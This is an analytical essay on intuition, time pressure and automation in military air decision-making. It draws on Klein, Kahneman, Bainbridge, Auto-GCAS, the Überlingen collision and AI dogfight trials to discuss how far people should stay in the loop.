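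The captain held fire but prepared in case he was wrong. He broke the radar locks, sent radio warnings and decided how close the F-4s could come before he would shoot. He also told the crew to watch for a sudden turn away, a sign that a pilot has released a missile. Another officer considered firing chaff, metallic strips that decoy missiles, but realised that it might divert a missile into the flagship. Eventually the F-4s left. According to Klein, the cruiser was USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake later that year.

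A decision analyst would have compared the expected harm of firing with that of holding fire. Let p be the probability that the F-4s are attacking, H the harm if the ship holds fire against an attacker, and W the harm if it shoots down an aircraft that wasn't attacking. If the only choices are to fire or hold, the captain should fire when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means when p is greater than W ÷ (H + W). If H is four times W, the captain should fire when the probability of attack exceeds one in five. Klein is right that this kind of analysis doesn't describe what the captain was doing, but he goes too far in dismissing it as irrelevant. A captain can conclude from a story that the F-4s are probably harmless without knowing how probable that has to be before holding fire is the right choice.

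The percentages from the Aegis study are also limited because they rest on what officers remembered, and someone who briefly considered an alternative may have forgotten it by the interview. The researchers also took their method from Klein's field and sorted the answers into its categories. Most importantly, they recorded how the officers decided but not how often they were right. Even in the case of the F-4s, Klein writes that nobody can say whether the captain was right to hold fire. The aircraft left, which is consistent with only harassing the ship, but they might also have left because the ship was plainly ready for them.

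### What makes intuition reliable

Kahneman had learned to distrust intuition in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After tests and an interview, he felt sure he could predict how well each candidate would do. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this feeling the illusion of validity. He and Klein expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

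Trustworthy intuition requires two conditions. The first is a regular environment, in which identifiable cues have a stable relationship with what happens next. The second is a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby has an infection before a blood test shows it, although at first they can't say how. People who predict political events decades ahead don't meet the first condition, so experience doesn't help them.

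A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but wins over time, and Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class because the best moves reliably improve the odds. They give no evidence for this, and "warfare" covers too many different tasks for one judgement to fit them all. They also say that professionals are usually expert at some parts of their job but not others. A review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which included several jobs that exist in an air force, found real skill among test pilots and photo interpreters, who study reconnaissance pictures, but poor performance among intelligence analysts.

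People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An air-defence crew could be misled in a similar way. If their ship locks its radar onto a harmless aircraft, the pilot may react in a way that looks hostile and seems to prove the crew right. The captain facing the F-4s kept his radar from locking on because he didn't want to provoke their pilots.

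A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds, because a skilled intuition and a lucky guess feel the same to the person who has them. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, and weak information is very consistent when it is repeated. If one sailor labels a contact hostile and three others repeat the label over the ship's internal radio, the captain hears four consistent reports that all rest on one piece of evidence.

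Story building is especially prone to this problem because a good story is one that fits together. Klein reports decision researcher Marvin Cohen's warning that people can explain away contradictory facts one at a time without noticing how many have accumulated. Colleagues are not a reliable check, because a confident judgement tends to persuade them too. However, Kahneman and Klein found that people seem to know the limits of their skill better in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. These conditions are more typical of flying an aircraft than of analysing intelligence.

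### Four tasks in the air

A close-range manoeuvre meets both conditions well. The physics is the same on every flight, and the pilot can see the opponent. Feedback comes within seconds, because the attacker either overshoots or stays behind, and both pilots can review a practice fight afterwards. A pilot can also repeat the same move many times in training. A pilot's sense of balance doesn't deserve the same trust. In cloud or at night, the inner ear can give a pilot a completely convincing feeling that a banked aircraft is level. This is one reason the F-16 needed software to pull it away from the ground.

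Conditions for developing reliable intuition are much less favourable when identifying distant aircraft. The officer works from speed, height, course and answers to radio calls, and the same cues can fit an attacker, an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. An enemy may also imitate a harmless aircraft. Feedback is scarce. A fighter that flies alongside can identify the aircraft in minutes, but most unidentified aircraft fly on, and the crew never learns what they were. If the crew shoots, it learns what the aircraft was too late to prevent a mistake. Simulators give prompt feedback, but the crew learns what the scenario's writers think an enemy looks like.

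Hostile aircraft are also rare most of the time, so even a skilled officer will often be wrong when judging a contact hostile. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 contacts are hostile and that an officer classifies 95% of both hostile and harmless contacts correctly. The officer flags 95 of the hostile aircraft, but also 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 16% of the flagged contacts are hostile. That is below the one-in-five threshold in the earlier example, so the officer should not fire based on the contact's appearance alone. During a missile attack, a much larger share of contacts is hostile, and the same judgement deserves much more weight. People who judge by resemblance tend to ignore these background rates.

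Choosing a strike target combines several tasks, and intuition is more trustworthy for some than for others. In Shanteau's review, photo interpreters did well and intelligence analysts did not. Recognising a missile launcher in a photograph is close to the interpreters' work, while predicting what the enemy will do once the launcher is gone is closer to the analysts'. Video often shows quickly whether the bomb hit, but it may take weeks to establish whether the people in the building were who the planners thought they were, if anyone finds out. The effect on the enemy's behaviour is hard to separate from everything else in the campaign. Good feedback about accuracy can therefore make a planner confident about the choice of targets, where feedback is poor. When the target will still be there in an hour, the planner also has time to compare options and a legal duty to be able to justify the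 choice.

An operator facing a tactic nobody has seen before has no pattern to recognise and has had no feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the structure's heat shielding had been damaged in a way they didn't expect. Experience can still help, because an expert who knows what normally happens may notice that the situation is different, an ability Kahneman and Klein regard as a mark of real expertise. An operator who notices this has reason to distrust the usual response, but still has to work out a better one or play for time, as the captain did with the F-4s. The first useful feedback comes from crews who survive the first encounters.

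### What time pressure does to experts and novices

Recognition should hold up well when time is short, because it takes little effort and makes few demands on memory. In a 1993 review of research on sudden stress, Klein reported that noise can interfere with the inner speech people think in. People under threat also pay attention to their own breathing and trembling, look at fewer cues and stick to their first interpretation of the situation. Some of these changes may help, since a person who looks at fewer cues may be concentrating on the important ones. In one experiment, people short of time did better with simple methods than by persisting with elaborate ones. In many of the studies stress did not lower the quality of decisions, and in some it raised it. These results are encouraging, but Klein had a theory to defend, and few of the studies resembled a ship under attack.

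Tests with naval crews give less reason to trust intuition. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy set up a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which put experienced crews in a simulated combat information centre and gave them many ambiguous contacts in a short time. Morrison and colleagues report that the crews sometimes lost awareness of the situation. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, or attributed one aircraft's behaviour to another. Some also kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned afterwards.

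These slips matter because recognition depends on the facts a person is working from. To an officer on a warship, an aircraft that descends as it approaches looks like an attacker, while one that climbs looks more like an airliner leaving an airport. Even an officer with excellent judgement can therefore misidentify an aircraft after misremembering one number.

A further experiment suggests that the limits of memory were impairing the crews' performance. Eight expert crews each went through two scenarios with their normal displays and two with an extra display that plotted what each aircraft had done so far, ranked the contacts by priority and listed the evidence for and against each one being a threat. The crews still made the decisions. With the extra display, the same crews identified significantly more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of a scenario, and they more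 often defended themselves in time against an imminent threat. The difference disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. The ranking may account for part of the gain, so memory was probably not the only problem.

Weapons directors, who guide fighters from the US Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft, had similar trouble. In interviews, they said it was hard to find a tanker on a crowded screen when a fighter urgently needed fuel. Researchers redesigned the screens and tested 17 directors, who had between 266 and 4,300 hours of experience with the old ones. Klein reports that after four and a half hours of training on the new screens, the directors let through 20% fewer enemy strikes in simulated missions and lost 15% fewer friendly aircraft. They can't have learned much about air combat in so few hours, so the old screens had been taking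 up time and attention that they needed for decisions.

Because the participants in both experiments were experienced, the results can't show how much worse novices would have done. Klein's model predicts that time pressure will hurt novices more, because people without stored patterns have to work through the options, which takes time. In a simulated airline flight, a missing pattern led a flight engineer to misread a rise in engine temperature. When an engine's oil pressure fell, the engineer reduced power instead of shutting the engine down. This cut the flow of fuel, which also helps to cool the engine, so the temperature rose. The engineer took the rise as a sign that the oil system was about to fail and shut the engine down. Training had covered the link between fuel flow and temperature, but the engineer had forgotten it.

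Klein and his colleagues found the same kind of gap when they examined about 450 decisions by firefighters, airline pilots and intensive-care nurses. The people interviewed admitted to 25 wrong choices, and a lack of experience explained 21 of them. Seven of those 21 involved a misleading comparison with an earlier case. The count leaves out confident errors that nobody recognised. There could be many of these in air defence, where crews seldom learn what an unidentified aircraft was.

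Crews may also suffer more from time pressure than individuals do. Klein notes that one person can save time by recognising a situation, whereas a team still has to share information, which haste disrupts. A captain who can recognise an attack still depends on a hurried sailor to report the right track number.

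## What changes in the loop when machines take over part of it?

The extra display that helped the naval crews left every decision to them. Other machines recommend actions or carry them out. How automation affects the people working with it depends on which part of their work it takes over and how completely.

### Four functions and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) names four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Its aim was to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how much, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

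Automated functions match the steps of the OODA loop fairly well. A radar that searches the sky and follows contacts by itself does some of the observing. Software that combines several sensors into one picture does some of the orienting. A program that recommends a weapon helps with deciding, and a missile that steers itself after launch carries out the action. Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* describes a 2004 version of the loop in which Rousseau and Breton renamed the steps data-gathering, situation-understanding, action-selection and action-implementation, so that programmers could build software to perform them.

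The match is loosest at orientation. Analysing information means combining data into an assessment, such as "this is probably an airliner", but Boyd's orientation also includes the experience and culture a person brings to the data. Software that analyses radar tracks well has therefore taken over part of orientation, and people disagree about whether it could take over the rest.

A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The usual scale for automating the decision has ten levels and goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978.

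| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
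| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7, the person is out of the loop, at least for that action. One system can be at different levels for different functions. Auto-GCAS, the software that pulls F-16s away from the ground, is near the top of the scale for all four functions. A "fire and forget" missile is near the top for the act but not for the decision.

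The scale does not account for how long the officer has to decide. An officer who must approve a strike is at level 5 whether he or she has two seconds or an hour.

### Where the time goes

Suppose an air-defence crew takes 60 seconds to observe and orient, 20 to decide and 5 to act. The decision takes up 24% of the 85-second loop. If new software cuts observing and orienting to 2 seconds, the loop shrinks to 27 seconds and the decision takes up 74% of it, although the crew still takes 20 seconds to decide.

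With the old equipment, halving the crew's decision time would have shortened the loop by 12%. Now it would shorten the loop by 37%, while software that ran instantly would save only 2 more seconds. Anyone who wants a faster loop will therefore focus on the crew's decision time.

Whether the person has to hurry depends on what sets the deadline. If a missile will arrive in 100 seconds, the old crew has 35 seconds for judgement after the 65 it needs for everything else, while the new crew has 93. But if the aim is to act before an opponent with similar software, commanders may use the saved time to act sooner, and then cut the 20 seconds allowed for the decision too. The person may also have to hurry because there are more decisions to make. Software that completes an assessment every 2 seconds can produce 30 a minute, and a person who needs 20 seconds for each can handle three. The commander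 can add people, let the other 27 wait, or allow only 2 seconds for each.

The example also assumes the decision still takes 20 seconds. The old crew had watched the aircraft for a minute before deciding, while the new crew receives a finished assessment and may need time to understand it. If that adds 15 seconds, the loop lasts 42 seconds and the person accounts for 83% of it.

Claims about speed often don't say whether they include the time a person takes to decide. In March 2026 the US admiral Brad Cooper wrote that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, while people will always make the final decision to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and gives an example from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using the Maven Smart System, a program that speeds up targeting, did work that had required 2,000 in 2003.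 If Cooper's "seconds" include the human decision, there is hardly any time for it; otherwise, the whole process takes longer than he suggests. Neither the time saved nor the reduction in staff measures whether the targets were the right ones.

### The work that is left

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers often automate a task because they regard the operator as unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

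Taking over from a machine can be hard even for an expert. An experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the plant swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, and timing is among the first to deteriorate. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore perform like a novice when taking over, at a moment when something is already wrong. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who takes over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

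Knowledge also fades without use. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

Automation can remove the practice people need to develop trustworthy intuition. If software handles 98 of every 100 radar contacts, an officer needs fifty times as long to assess the same number personally. The remaining two will probably be the most unusual, so the officer also sees too few ordinary contacts to learn what normal looks like.

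An operator also needs what researchers call situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is present, what it means and what it will probably do next. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Somebody who has to take over within seconds must act with very little situation awareness.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that is used because it decides faster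 and weighs more factors than a person can. The person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

She thought only a reliable automatic response would do when a failure develops within seconds, and that nobody should build the system if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Auto-GCAS fits this rule because an unconscious pilot can't take over. For slower failures, she recommended regular manual work or simulator practice. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also have to learn general ways of solving problems. The best automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most operator training.

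Some of the evidence she reviewed points the other way. In one experiment, pilots planned less deeply with an autopilot on when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They planned more deeply with it on when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. Automation can free a pilot's attention for the problem that matters, provided the pilot knows about it.

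### Which help does most harm when it fails

Bainbridge's argument rested on scattered studies. In 2014 German and American researchers pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it extended to a later function, such as selecting an action as well as analysing information, or operated at a higher level within the same function. They measured the effect on performance with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1, where +1 would mean that performance improved with every increase in automation.

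More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked (average tau +0.51) and to worsen it when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand (average tau −0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (tau −0.29), but the results were mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

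The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared help with analysing a situation against help with choosing an action. Tau rose to +0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that people who choose their own actions keep better track of what is happening. This has become an influential reason to automate the first half of the loop more fully than the second. Doing so is a sensible precaution, but the −0.90 is weak support for a general rule because only two of the six experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and the analysis was based on whether differences were statistically significant, not on how big they were.

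A wrong recommendation can be harder to notice than a complete breakdown because it may look just like a right one. In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people choose engagements in a simulated targeting task. One kind of aid supplied only information, and three others helped with the decision. All four made decisions faster when they were correct. When the aids were right most of the time, the decision aids' occasional errors reduced accuracy more than the information aid's did. When the aids were wrong more often, both kinds did harm. A likely reason for the difference with the more reliable aids is that people given only information still have to compare the options and may notice that something doesn't fit, whereas people given a recommendation can skip the comparison, which is one route to automation bias.

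An experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports leaving weapon release to the pilot. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but they controlled weapon release than when the computer did everything. Having a part in the attack apparently kept them alert. Faster responses do not necessarily mean better judgement, though, because an alert pilot can still release a weapon at the wrong target.

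The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning question how far results like these apply outside the laboratory. They want the field to study real operating environments instead of constrained, artificial tasks, because people in those environments may not behave as models of functions and levels predict. A student doing three tasks on a screen is a poor substitute for a watch team that has worked together for months. The experiments make it plausible that automating decisions harms performance more than automating analysis does when something fails, but an air force can't use them to estimate how large the harm will be.

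### Two loops at different speeds

In these experiments the machine helps with steps in one human loop. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) instead give the person and the machine a loop each, building on diagrams by LaMonica and colleagues (2022). The two loops may run at very different rates and meet only where one passes information to the other. A recommendation from the machine's "decide" step enters the person's loop at "observe", so the person has to notice it, make sense of it and decide whether to use it.

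Their example is an imaginary airport where software recommends a new landing order when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. A real incident in December 2023 inspired it. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner.

Software could help such a controller or add to the workload. If it updates the landing order every 2 seconds and the controller needs 20 seconds to assess one, up to ten new versions can arrive in the meantime. Even a recommendation that stays the same is useless if it takes too long to understand. After enough bad experiences, controllers may ignore the software or follow it without understanding it. Both responses can come from the same design fault, so telling controllers to change how much they trust the software would not fix it.

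The software could partly remedy the constant changes by replacing the landing order only when a new one was clearly better. Engineers use the same method, called hysteresis, to keep an indicator light from flickering. A light that turns green when a reading is above 50% and red when it is below will flicker if the reading hovers around 50%. Engineers can instead make it turn green at 55% and go back to red only at 45%. With hysteresis, the controller would sometimes work from a slightly inferior landing order, but the order would stay the same long enough to use.

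Blaha goes further and proposes that the machine's orientation should include a model of its operator, so that it can predict when that person is likely to make an error or need help. In principle, the software could then hold back an update while the controller was overloaded. Bainbridge had doubts about a similar idea in 1983. She wrote that nobody knew how much operators would be confused by displays that changed without their asking.

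### From a loop to "predict-act"

Some designers avoid the mismatch by taking the human decision out of the fast loop. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, published in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, White (2026) argues that this is turning Boyd's loop into a one-way arrow.

White describes the change in three stages. In the first, software merges observing and orienting into what he calls recognition. In the F-35 fighter, for instance, it combines radar, cameras and data links into a single picture on the pilot's visor. In the second, software anticipates what the enemy might do, and people decide how to respond. In the last, which he calls "predict-act", software calculates the most likely outcome with a confidence score and acts if the score passes a threshold. A person sets the threshold beforehand but does not decide individual cases.

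A predict-act system needs the same kind of threshold for firing as the captain facing the Iranian F-4s. The probability that the target is attacking must exceed W ÷ (H + W), where W is the harm from a mistaken shot and H is the harm from holding fire against an attacker. If H is four times W, as it might be during a missile attack, the threshold is 20%. In a tense peace, a mistaken shot might start a war, so W could be nine times H and the threshold 90%. White likewise wants commanders to demand near-certainty in a murky crisis and accept less certainty when defending against fast attacks. People still make the moral judgement, but they make it earlier, when they set the threshold for a whole class of cases.

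The method works only if the confidence score matches the actual probability that a contact is hostile. Suppose engineers train a model on exercises in which half the contacts are hostile, and it gives a certain contact a 95% chance of being hostile. That score means the evidence favours "hostile" by 19 to 1. In peacetime, if only one contact in 100 is hostile, the same evidence gives a chance of about 16%, as it did for the officer who classified 95% of contacts correctly. The model would still report 95%, so a system with a 90% threshold would fire when it should not.

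White warns that an enemy could also feed false signals to the sensors, and that models trained on the past will miss events unlike anything in it. He fears that automated systems on opposing sides could set each other off, as competing trading algorithms did on 6 May 2010, when they wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Most prices recovered that afternoon, but lost ships and aircraft could not be replaced so quickly.

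His account of the trend is less convincing than his warnings. He gives Aegis, the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as examples of systems already at the last stage, because they calculate where an incoming weapon will be and fire at that point. Physics largely determines a missile's path over the next few seconds. Predicting what a pilot intends is much harder, and success at intercepting missiles is little evidence that machines are ready to do it. Aegis crews have also spent decades making the kind of decisions that he describes as disappearing.

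Acting on a prediction does not have to break the loop. Boyd's diagram has an arrow from orientation straight to action, and feedback still returns to observation afterwards. An article in the Dutch journal Militaire Spectator describes a cycle called PAIM (predict, act, indicate and model), which starts with a prediction but has people actively search for signs that it was wrong and correct the model. A predict-act system stops being a loop only if nobody builds that search into it, or if the first action can't be undone.

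One reader replied to White that what he calls recognition is really better-organised observation. A fused picture on a visor shows the pilot what is there, but the pilot still has to notice what is missing, imagine how a response might fail and find an explanation that fits. Klein's experts did all of this in addition to matching patterns. The objection is fair for the F-35. There is a longer-running dispute about whether it holds for every machine.

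### Can a machine orient?

Johnson (2022), a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues in detail in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that machines cannot take over orientation. A machine learning model finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. This works in stable settings with plenty of data, but in war an opponent deliberately changes the pattern, and some events, such as nuclear war, have hardly any data. People can reason from a few odd facts to the best explanation and reflect on their own thinking. They also understand what a commander wants, what the law allows and what a nation would sacrifice soldiers for. Johnson thinks these abilities are what Boyd meant by orientation, and that no amount of data can replace them.

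He adds that limiting AI to small tactical decisions would not contain the risk, because a mistaken shot by one unit can start a crisis between governments. As forces use AI more widely, they need more human judgement at every level of command.

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty when a warning system mistook light reflecting off clouds for American missiles. Petrov judged the alarm false, later explaining that a real attack would have involved far more than the handful of missiles on his screen. He drew on knowledge of how wars start, which the warning system did not contain.

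Blaha takes the opposite view and gives the machine a loop with its own "orient" stage, which would combine data analysis with predictions about both people and machines. This is a design proposal, not a demonstration, but it exposes a weakness in Johnson's argument, which depends partly on how orientation is defined. If orientation requires genetic heritage and a culture, machines don't have it. For someone waiting for a decision, it matters more whether the machine's picture of the situation is right. A model also has a history of a kind, made up of its training data, the labels people gave that data and the goals they set. The reader who replied to White pointed out that such a model's orientation is already formed when the model enters a war. The model therefore has an orientation, though it may be a dangerous one.

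Johnson limited his case to narrow systems that are "static, pre-defined, and isolated", and conceded that a machine with general intelligence could complete the whole loop without people. General-purpose models in 2026 do not fit that description. They can work through problems that nobody has posed before, propose explanations, test them and revise them as new facts come in, so the claim that machines can only repeat patterns from the past no longer holds. Such a model could make Petrov's inference if it were given his screen and some background on nuclear strategy.

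His point about missing data holds up better, especially for the specialised models that sort radar tracks or pick out vehicles in video. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, warns that such models get worse unpredictably outside the conditions they were trained for. A targeting model trained in one region can give wrong answers with high confidence in another, and neither the operators nor the system can be relied on to detect the error. A more capable model could be added to check the result, but it would be reasoning from the same faulty input, much as an officer does after misremembering a track number. Scarce feedback limits machines as well as people, because if nobody finds out what most unidentified aircraft were, there are few correct answers to train on.

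The choice of W and H also stays with people, for a different reason. A model can estimate how many people a mistaken shot would kill, and it can apply whatever weights a commander gives it. But deciding how much risk to accept for one's own crew to spare strangers is a matter of authority and responsibility, which a model does not gain by becoming more intelligent.

More accurate software makes Bainbridge's problem harder. Suppose a crew handles 100 contacts a day. If the software gets one contact in 20 wrong, the crew sees five errors a day and stays in practice at catching them. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, it makes an error once every 100 days on average, and a crew member who disagrees with it on any other day is mistaken.

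## How well do machines make decisions in the cockpit?

Two machines already in service override a pilot's judgement in an emergency. One pulls fighters away from the ground, and the other tells airliner crews to climb or descend when a collision is close. Each makes one narrow decision from good data and has a long record. AI agents that can fly a whole air fight are much newer, and in the published tests none has had to work out whether the other aircraft was an enemy.

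### Avoiding the ground

Auto-GCAS checks an F-16's recovery path against a stored terrain map. It gets the aircraft's position from GPS and starts the recovery at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres a second, losing about 177 metres of height every second. Rolling the wings level takes, say, one second. A five-g pull-up then curves the flight path in an arc with a radius of roughly 1,560 metres, and the aircraft drops another 460 metres before it is level. The whole recovery needs about 635 metres. At 1,000 metres above the ground, the pilot still has (1,000 − 635) ÷ 177, or about two seconds, before the recovery has to start, so the software does not act yet. It acts when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain, which in this dive is somewhere between 680 and 780 metres above the ground.

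Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' three rules for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first forbids any manoeuvre that would cause a loss of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second requires the software to stay in the background while pilots fly low, attack ground targets or keep close formation. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

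This design makes sense because pilots had switched off the F-16's older, premature warnings, and they can override Auto-GCAS too, as Defence Blog notes. The drawback is that the software may sometimes fail to intervene when a pilot needs help. Engineers have tried to reduce that risk since 2010 by adjusting how the software predicts the flight path and how much spare height it allows, Edwards Air Force Base reports.

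In tests that ended in 2010, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both pilot counts exceed the ten lives the Air Force had expected it to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

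Calling an event a "save" means judging what would otherwise have happened. That judgement is fairly reliable when the pilot was unconscious and seconds from the ground, although the instructor who watched the 2016 rescue could not tell whether the pilot or the system had recovered the aircraft until he saw the cockpit recording. The laboratory also states that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Checking that figure would require the crash rate per flying hour with and without the system, including any crashes it failed to prevent. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, revived the programme in 2003 after finding a similar gap in the study that had been used against it, which gave the number of accidents but not the hours flown.

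Taiwan began fitting the collision avoidance system to its F-16Vs in 2026, after losing a jet and its pilot in January. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that a computer failure may have caused the crash. If so, the system might not have saved the pilot.

### Avoiding other aircraft

Unlike the ground, another aircraft may also be manoeuvring to avoid a collision. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft to find their distance and height. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left, so two aircraft 12 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres a second have about 30 seconds. If both carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots usually fly the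 manoeuvre themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and some of his equipment was out of service for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. One of the Russian pilots pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller, who had no display of the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. The Russian crew descended as he had instructed, while the cargo crew descended in response to TCAS. The aircraft collided, killing all 71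 people aboard.

The weakness was already known, because two Japanese airliners had nearly collided seventeen months earlier after a similar conflict between TCAS and a controller. The rules at the time were unclear about which instruction took priority, and the Russian airline's manual gave more weight to the controller. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite. Once a pilot reports doing so, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to climb or descend until the danger has passed. Engineers later changed the software to reverse its instructions sooner if one aircraft isn't complying. Airbus also let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre on some of its airliners.

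The controller's instruction at Überlingen would probably have prevented the collision if the 757 had stayed level, and TCAS's instructions would have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so the accident doesn't prove that the machine judged better than the man. TCAS deserves priority mainly because it can coordinate both aircraft at once, which requires both crews to obey it every time. Obeying an unnecessary TCAS alarm also does little harm, since the airliner only changes height for a while, whereas an air-defence crew that obeys a false alarm may shoot down an airliner.

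### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

A dogfight is much more complex than a pull-up because the opponent reacts. In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered AI agents that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their fights. The pilot flew the simulator in a virtual-reality headset.

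The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position and speed at all times, while the pilot had to keep the other jet in sight. Nobody could be hurt, so the agent had little reason to avoid a collision. It made aggressive head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid for human pilots because the jets may collide. The agents had not yet been trained to follow safety rules (Defense News, 2024). The fights were impressive evidence that the agent could fly and shoot precisely, but the conditions favoured it and were unfamiliar to the pilot. In the last fight he changed his tactics and survived longer.

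DARPA then put agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it and make it handle like other types. In December 2022, DARPA's agents dogfought simulated opponents, while the Air Force Research Laboratory tested other agents in longer-range fights. The agents had to stay within real airspace boundaries, and a safety pilot sat ready to take control. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Boyd had studied the same mismatch between simulation and flight for NASA in the 1970s, with human pilots.

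In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots had a switch to turn off the AI agent, but AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to use it to take over.

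The agents apparently still did not have to find the opponent themselves, since Lockheed Martin, in a later announcement, contrasted its own trial with earlier ones that used simulated target data. The flights showed that an AI agent can manoeuvre hard and close to another jet without endangering it, which AlphaDogfight had not shown. US officials did not say who won the fights against the crewed F-16, so the public cannot tell whether the agent fought better than the pilot.

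### Longer ranges and real sensors

Modern air combat is mostly fought with missiles beyond visual range, so each pilot has to judge when to approach, fire and turn away. Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, and Helsing, a German defence company, tested an AI agent called Centaur on this task in flight. The flights took place over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025, according to Helsing (2025).

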